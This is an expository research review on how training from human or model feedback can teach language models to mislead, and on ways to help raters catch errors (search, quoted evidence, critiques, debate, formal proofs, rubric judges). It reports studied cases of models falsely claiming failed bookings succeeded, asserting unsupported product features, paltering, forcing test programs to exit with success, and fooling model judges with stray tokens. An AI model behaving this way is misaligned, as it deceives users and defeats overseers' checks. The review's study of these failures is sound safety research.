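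Standard tests also missed the change. Even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored about the same as before on a toxicity test and on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. When 2% of the users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from before. These tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce harmful advice from the chatbot therapist but improved its scores on the standard tests. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it more often steered users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely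 to flag as harmful.

The simulated users limit what we can conclude. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad behaviour, and they consider one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows how readily models learn to exploit flawed feedback, but not how often real people give it. The result also applies less to paid raters than to users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share.

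### False claims in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often training on user satisfaction leads an assistant to claim more than it knows. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made with indifference to its truth. In their simulated shop, the assistant can see a table of product features, but the customer can see only the prices. The customer wants a particular feature, and the table shows that the cheapest product has it, shows that it doesn't, or gives no information. Liang and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a version trained in earlier research for users' immediate satisfaction.

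| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the table supports 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. Since the table confirms the feature in a third of cases overall, a customer learns almost nothing from the assistant's "yes" after training. Meanwhile, the share of answers that received the highest satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

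The model could have become worse at recognising which products had the feature, or it could have stopped reporting what it recognised. To separate these explanations, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to a statement being true. They compared this with what it told the customer, $y$, which is 1 for a claim that the statement is true and 0 for a claim that it is false. Their index of indifference to truth is

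$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the probabilities closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. (A model that always claimed the opposite of what it considered true would also score 0, since its claims would still depend on the truth.) After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly kept its information about the products but relied on it less when talking to customers.

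Some of the misleading answers contained no false statements, so a fact-checker who tested each sentence separately would find nothing wrong with them. For example, an assistant can describe an investment fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. This is called paltering. Before training, paltering harmed people's buying decisions about as much as unsupported claims did. After training, its estimated harm nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured.

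The four kinds of misleading language became more common by 27 to 58 points in the shop, but by only 8 to 10 points in a broader set of conversations with assistants and 4 to 10 points on political questions. Another language model labelled the text, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The claims about product features are firmer evidence because the researchers could check them against a known table. But they come from a setting where a false "yes" pleases the customer at once and disappoints them only after the rating.

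### When approval and accuracy rise together

RLHF has also made models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

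These gains over GPT-3 reflect both training on ratings and imitating contractors' demonstrations. Contractors also identified the inventions, so the 21% and 41% leave out any they missed. If training made inventions harder to notice, the true improvement was smaller than the measured one.

The rise from 49% to 72% in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is better evidence, because they measured it against gold labels and compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Surprisingly, the reward came from ordinary human preferences, not from verdicts on these reading questions, yet it favoured correct answers strongly enough to teach the model to find more of them. Shapira and colleagues' results also support this, since choosing the highest-scoring of several answers reduced agreement with users' mistakes on most of their prompts.

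Differences in what the source of the reward could check explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. Wen and colleagues' reward models weren't given the story, Williams and colleagues' users couldn't see the failed booking, and Liang and colleagues' customers couldn't see the product table. In all three cases, training made the model more misleading. Chandna and colleagues' reward model was given the whole story, and accuracy rose. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors also had the original text when they checked summaries for made-up details.

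The experiments also differ in other ways. Apart from GPT-4o and InstructGPT, they mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial use, though Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model with 27 billion. Judges may also fail to use facts they have access to. Wen and colleagues' readers misjudged more than 40% of the original answers with the story open beside them. A rater who judges an unfamiliar factual claim from memory has less information than those readers had.

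## What helps raters find more errors?

Training a model on ratings assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is true when an answer is simple to test. For example, people who can't solve the bat-and-ball puzzle can still check an answer by adding up the two prices. It is less true for facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They could search the web and spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence, but their verdicts matched the gold label only 75.1% of the time.

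Approving an answer also takes more work than rejecting it, because one false claim makes an answer wrong, but a rater has to check every claim to be sure that it is right. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them false, and a rater has time to check two at random. The rater finds the error 10% of the time. If an assistant narrows the search to four claims, including the false one, the same two checks find it 50% of the time. But a rater who relies on the list never finds the error if the list omits it, so in this example the list is worth using only if it includes the false claim more than 20% of the time.

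### Web search

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether search results help people notice made-up content in language models' answers. They used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write accurate answers to 54 questions from TruthfulQA, as well as answers with minor or major fabrications. Each of 560 people in the United States rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found. The design resembles that of the group's earlier experiment on warnings.

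| | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor invention | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major invention | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches both lowered belief in the inventions, but only people who searched for themselves rated accurate answers higher. The gap in ratings between accurate answers and minor inventions grew from 0.32 points without search to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. People still rated the minor inventions above the midpoint of the scale, although about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer.

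Without search, these inventions were more convincing than those in the earlier experiment, where GPT-3.5's minor inventions averaged 3.29 and its major ones 2.56. This may be because newer models write more believable falsehoods, but the participants and the questions selected also differed.

Search also made people like the model less. Their overall opinion of it averaged 3.3 out of 5 in both search groups and 3.55 in the group without search. Adding search results may therefore help users notice errors but lower the satisfaction scores they give.

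*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured how often people choose to check a chatbot's answers, which experiments that require them to search can't do. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

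The number of ordinary websites that people visited did not predict their accuracy. This is probably partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname. French Guiana has more, but it is a French territory. Participants who searched could easily find pages that seemed to confirm the chatbot's wrong answer.

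Yazan and colleagues recommend checking with other AI tools, because people who used them more were more accurate. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. The people who used the tools more may therefore have been more accurate even without them.

Other experiments also found that searching can fail or do harm. Yazan and colleagues cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found in five experiments that searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2024), who had people answer medical questions. Among people with an AI assistant, those who searched the web agreed with it less blindly and answered more accurately, but people with the assistant still did worse overall than people without it.

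Research can also strengthen people's belief in an answer they have already read. In the second of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched long answers by GPT-4 online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. As a possible remedy, one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research its claims, but this gave no overall advantage.

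People who look things up can still reach the wrong verdict. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowdworkers used a custom search engine to judge eight statements about COVID-19. They consulted several kinds of source, including fact-checking and health websites, but still misjudged some of the statements. However, Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, concludes from a series of such experiments that crowdworkers' judgements often align with experts' and improve over time.

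### Quotations, reasons and verdicts

A developer can have a model do the searching instead. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an assistant that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

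People did better on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest gives an overall accuracy of

$$87.7 + \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3\%$$

This outperforms the assistant without improving anyone's judgement. It only requires a measure of confidence that shows where the assistant is likely to be wrong.

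Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the assistant's work. On the 280 hard sentences, only one of nine versions made individual raters significantly more accurate. That version showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the reasoning and verdict. Raters who saw it were 73.3% accurate, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly (64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without).

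Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right. But raters then did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. If an assistant is right with probability $q$, raises accuracy by $g$ points when it is right and lowers it by $l$ points when it is wrong, the overall change is

$$qg - (1-q)l$$

The assistant was right on 60.5% of the hard sentences ($q$ = 0.605) and raised accuracy on those by about 15 points ($g$), so a loss of about 23 points on the other sentences would cancel the gain. With the same effects, an assistant that was right on 87.7% of sentences would raise overall accuracy by about 10 points. A developer who tests an assistant on ordinary answers may therefore find that it helps, even if it does nothing for the hard cases where people's judgement is most needed.

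Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages from Wikipedia. According to Yazan and colleagues, people who saw the explanations checked claims faster and about as accurately overall, but were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. Jain and colleagues report that in Si and colleagues' work, showing explanations for both sides reduced this harm but also made people reject more correct advice.

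Quotations are safer than verdicts, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that a quotation, though certainly from the web page, might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A quotation stating that French Guiana has more forest per person than anywhere else could be genuine and true and still support the wrong answer to the question about countries, because French Guiana is not a country. A program can confirm that the words appear on the page, but someone has to judge whether they answer the question. Wen and colleagues' reading model also supported wrong answers with quotations taken out of context.

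When several raters judged each hard sentence using the quotations, the majority was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these verdicts with the assistant's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set.

The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of raters. Individuals working without help matched the gold label on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, probably because of practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Showing raters the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and raters who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those working alone. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore hinder the experienced raters a developer employs for months.

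### Written criticism

A model can also write a critique, which points out faults in an answer. Critiques suit raters with little time, because one confirmed fault is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied models that criticise their own answers, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, which criticises other models' output. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

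McAleese and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more thorough critic also reports more faults that don't exist. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 right ones. A rater who checks only the flagged answers has 26 to read instead of 100 and can find up to 8 errors. A rater who rejects all 26 without checking them also rejects 18 right answers. A more cautious critic might flag 6 wrong answers and 5 right ones. The rater then has only 11 answers to read but can find at most 6 errors.

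Which critic is better depends on how long a check takes, how much harm a missed error does, and whether the rater can recognise an invented fault. A rater who can do so helps even without finding any errors that the critic missed, because fewer correct answers lose reward for faults they don't have. But an invented fault can be as plausible as an invented fact, and a rater who can't check the answer may not be able to check the criticism either.

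People also differ in how readily they correct a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. Those with a less favourable view of AI corrected more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were already right. Fewer than half of the annotators had answered the survey about their attitudes, so this is weak evidence for hiring sceptical raters. If errors were rarer, the sceptics' unnecessary changes could also outweigh the errors they caught.

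### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise models that are more capable than their judges. They hoped that refuting a false claim would be easier than making one convincing, which would give the model defending the correct answer an advantage. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an answer that is right half the time.

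Early experiments on debate gave conflicting results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relate to differences in what the participants could see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about reading questions did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) showed the source text to the debaters but not the judge, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge. They found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues also found that stronger advisers in consultancy won more agreement but made judges less accurate.

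Judges who cannot see the text being debated can learn about it from the debate. If one debater quotes half of a passage, the other can quote the rest, while a single adviser can leave it out. Judges have less to learn when they have the same information as the debaters. In this case, Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges, found no consistent advantage for debate over letting the judge answer directly. In one of the versions that Jain and colleagues tested, raters saw opposing arguments about whether a sentence was accurate. The arguments neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they could search the web themselves.

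In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with 68 human judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical ones. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. A session took about 11 minutes. The table groups adviser sessions by whether the adviser defended the right verdict.

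| | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser defends right verdict | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser defends wrong verdict | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Wrong advisers lowered judges' accuracy as much as right advisers raised it. Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser disagreed.

The comparison favours debate, however, because the single adviser was right only half of the time, and real models are right much more often. If people responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way, their accuracy would pass the debate's 70% once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%. A user who only wants the right answer might do better with one good adviser than with a debate.

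For training, the difference in approval between right and wrong answers matters more than the judge's overall accuracy. Judges accepted the adviser's verdict 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference of 21 percentage points. In the debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a difference of 40 points. Debate therefore rewarded being right almost twice as strongly, even though judges would reach more correct verdicts with a mostly reliable adviser than with debate.

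Debate raised accuracy by about seven points, both for people with mainstream views and for the other group. According to the abstract, debate helped people with mainstream views most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, which had lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people and newer models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant judged a statement, read one debate and judged it again. In the main condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

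The two groups started ten points apart, which partly explains the difference in their gains. Their final scores differ by nine points, but this gap could be due to chance because the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, judging from the percentages. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups that read debates, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is stronger evidence that reading a debate helps.

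The researchers also combined individual verdicts into small-group votes, which were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Voting helped only once the debate had made most individuals right. Discussion among the participants after they had read the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of all judgements.

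### Does help beat trusting the model?

These trials resemble sandwiching, a method Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts use an aid to supervise a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and experts, who know the right answers, score the result. The method gets its name because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Sandwiching lets researchers test an aid now that may later have to work on models whose answers even experts can't check.

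In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people discuss difficult questions with a language model. These people did better than either people or the model working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler possible explanation, which is that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. On questions of factual knowledge, people who took more than one turn in the conversation were less likely to answer correctly. Some may have taken more turns because the question was harder, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with people successfully cross-examining the model.

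This strategy can beat both the person and the model without detecting a single error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.70 = 76\%$$

The six-point gain comes entirely from knowledge the person has and the model lacks. The gain shrinks as models improve and disappears once the model has all of the person's knowledge.

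Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that their 192 participants probably could not answer unaided. GPT-4 was right on 75% of them, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This made them more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. When a model is right three times out of four, each percentage point of accuracy lost on the questions it gets right cancels three points gained on those it gets wrong, so an aid that makes people doubt the model helps overall only if it raises doubt mainly about the wrong answers.

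Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better judge, and worse than the system alone when the system was. This explains why Jain and colleagues first looked for the sentences on which people still had an advantage.

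An aid that doesn't beat the model on overall accuracy may still be useful in training if it improves raters' discernment, so studies of aids should report both.

### Working without the assistant again

Raters may not always have an AI assistant, and the assistant may sometimes be wrong, so it matters how well they find errors on their own after using one. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed pairs of headlines and images with an AI system. Their accuracy at telling real items from fake ones rose from about 60% to 90%, but returned to 60% when they judged new items without the system.

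The same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then followed 67 people for four weeks in a study led by Rani and Danry. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people were 21 percentage points more accurate while they had the assistant, a gain that Conner-Simons also reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. But by the fourth week, their accuracy had fallen by 15.3 points on new items that they judged alone immediately after using the assistant. They had become worse mainly at recognising fake items.

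People may have relaxed after a conversation in which the assistant did the checking, which is how the researchers also interpret the decline. It is not clear evidence that the assistant made them less able to recognise false news, because their unaided accuracy before they used it should then have fallen too, and that did not change significantly over the four weeks. If a rater has help with only some answers, even a temporary loss of vigilance could cancel much of the benefit of that help.

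People did not learn to judge claims better with the assistant's help in either study, though Jain and colleagues' raters apparently improved with practice. One plausible reason is that those raters had to reach verdicts themselves, often without any help, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Jain and colleagues also cite experiments in which requiring people to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it. A developer could use the same order with raters with little extra effort, then compare each rater's initial and final decisions to see whether the assistant's advice was correcting mistakes or causing them.

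## When can something other than a rater's judgement supply the reward?

Even raters with good help miss errors, so developers also train models on rewards that don't depend on a person noticing the errors. A computer can run a program the model wrote, or compare the model's numerical answer with a known one. Another language model can look up the claims in an answer, or grade it against a list of requirements.

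### How much training still uses human ratings?

The leading laboratories don't disclose what share of their later training uses human preference ratings. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists human feedback among its training techniques, along with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles. It also says it hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to test the models' safety. It doesn't give the number of ratings or say how much they affect factual accuracy as opposed to tone.

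The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published more about R1, a model it released in January 2025. For mathematics, programming and logic, R1's reward came from fixed rules. For general requests, where it had no such rules, DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better answer in each pair, so most of the preferences used to train R1 came from a model rather than from people. DeepSeek applied this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the answers don't improve. Other developers may combine rules and preferences differently, and OpenAI was still adding users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward in April 2025.

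### Answers that a computer can check

R1's rule for a mathematics problem needs only a known answer. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a fixed place. A program compares this with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

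$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.58. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, this way without human ratings or demonstrations of reasoning, and that version's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

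A rule that checks only the final answer gives no reward for confident wording, extra length or flattery, which removes most of the rater errors described so far. But a lucky guess, or two mistakes that cancel out, still earns the full reward. Raters can also score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, whereas the rule gives both 0, so a guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is part of why models continue to guess.

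Wen and colleagues' rule based on two easy tests showed that the reward for programs is only as good as the tests. A model can also learn to bypass the tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI model that learned during training to make the program exit with a success code before all the tests had run. A rater who read that program would probably have objected.

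Few questions have an answer that a short program can check, even in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds tests for AI systems, notes that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement. The exceptions include problems that ask for an object with certain properties, which is much easier to check than to find. A computer can verify every step of a general proof, but only if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean.

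### Seven hundred manuscripts, some of them verified

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs" (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The collection had 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. That would be about 156 of the 372, leaving about 216 for which readers had to rely on the written argument or on OpenAI's word.

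OpenAI had set a stricter standard in August by releasing ten results, each with a complete Lean proof (Quartz, 2026). Formalising hundreds of results is a much larger job. Epoch AI notes that one earlier proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had formalised before.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*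 (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the faults someone noticed in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

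Errors can spread further when results build on one another. The collection includes a 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results in the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. If each of the three proofs had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all three were correct would be 73%.

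The number of failed attempts matters too. Suppose a model answers 4,000 problems, 300 of them correctly, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof and only 2% of the wrong ones. The reviewer accepts 74 wrong proofs, so about a fifth of the accepted proofs are wrong. In training, when a model rarely solves a problem, even a reviewer who is hardly ever fooled gives many of the rewards to wrong answers. A formal check avoids this because it accepts almost no invalid proofs.

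### What Lean leaves for people to check

When a computer accepts a Lean proof, it has verified that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check whether that statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Four days after the 2026 release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed this. The check can be quite small. The formal statement of the collection's best-known result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake.

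The written paper needs a separate check, because a correct Lean proof can accompany a wrong written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. The model instead produced a valid proof from the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could conclude that the original argument was sound.

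They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

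A reward for proofs that Lean accepts would have the same limits. It would teach a model to prove formal statements, but not to explain its proofs correctly or translate questions faithfully into Lean. If the model also chose how to formalise a question, it could earn the reward by proving an easier statement.

Readers' impressions of the manuscripts were a poor guide to their correctness. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) would have put one paper "straight into the bin". Both were judging the writing, and a badly written paper can contain a correct theorem. Earlier experiments mostly found readers making the opposite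 mistake of accepting a false answer because it was well written.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

For ordinary factual writing, developers can build a reward from sources. A model splits an answer into short claims that a reader could check separately. A search tool finds documents about each claim, another model checks whether they support it, and a formula turns the results into a reward. Lin, Gao and colleagues used an early version in *FLAME* (2024). They argued that ordinary preference training encourages false claims because it rewards longer and more detailed answers, and they added a factuality reward for prompts that ask for facts.

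The obvious formula for the reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. The table shows how precision and two alternatives score three hypothetical answers to a request for a scientist's biography.

| | One safe sentence | Detailed answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 1 | 17 | 28 |
| Precision | 100% | 85% | 70% |
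| Reward only if every claim is supported | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for each supported claim | 1 | 17 | 28 |

Rewarding precision favours the sentence "She was a scientist", which tells the reader almost nothing. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier attempts to train for precision led to shorter and less detailed answers. An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Rewarding the number of supported claims favours the padded answer, despite its 12 unsupported ones.

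Developers therefore combine several quantities. Suppose the reward is precision plus a bonus for the number of supported claims $F$, with a weight $w$:

$$R = \text{precision} + w \ln(1 + F)$$

In the example, the detailed answer wins if $w$ is between about 0.07 and 0.31. A smaller weight favours the single sentence, and a larger one favours padding. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance, with a language model judging relevance. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the all-or-nothing rule for long answers, with a penalty based on how relevant and dense the information is. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain. It prepares these lists before training, which avoids slow and expensive searches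 while the model learns.

Claim-by-claim checking can catch the errors raters miss most often, such as a wrong date in a confident paragraph, because the checker looks up every claim, not just the suspicious ones. But its results depend on the sources. If a false statement is common on the web, training rewards the model for repeating it, and a true claim that no document mentions may count against the answer. Checkers also make mistakes, and one as accurate as Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant would misjudge two or three claims in an answer of 20. Claim-by-claim checking also misses paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead.

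### Models as judges

A developer can also use a language model as the judge in place of a rater. The judge receives the request, one or two answers and some instructions, and returns a score or a preference. It can read a long answer in seconds without tiring, so it avoids the mistakes that come from haste and fatigue. Its knowledge may also exceed a typical rater's. Depending on how it was trained, it may favour long or confident answers, as raters do. Jha found that AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

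Written rubrics narrow the judge's task. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for particular conversations, each worth a number of points. A reward can be calculated the same way. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the symptoms began, and deducts 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. A physician has already decided that an ambulance is needed, so the judge only has to check whether the answer says to call one. But if the answer also contains an invented survival rate, it loses no points, because no criterion covers that. Rubrics therefore protect against the errors their writers foresaw, and they still depend on human judgement to write the criteria.

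The rules a judge follows can create biases of their own. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its model Kimi K2 describes a judge with a rule against answers that open by praising the user. Other rules discouraged disclaimers and hedges, so Moonshot AI warns that the judge may favour confident answers even when the matter is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues suspected the same preference in human raters.

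Model judges also have weaknesses that no person would share. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question, the correct answer and a response to grade. The models sometimes marked a response as correct when it consisted of only a colon, or of an opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce only such openings. A developer can train the judge to reject these tricks, but reinforcement learning rewards any response that scores well, so the model may learn another trick that is harder to spot.

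When a single model is the only judge, its errors are systematic. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-OSS-120B for all of its scoring. If such a judge treats a common misconception as true, it rewards that misconception every time, whereas a group of raters would disagree about it. A second model's verdict can also be hard to interpret. The mathematician who wrote the *Information Age* article asked ChatGPT about the 2026 manuscripts, and the reply described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". Without an expert or a formal proof, a reader can't tell which of the two models is wrong.

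### Work that people still have to judge

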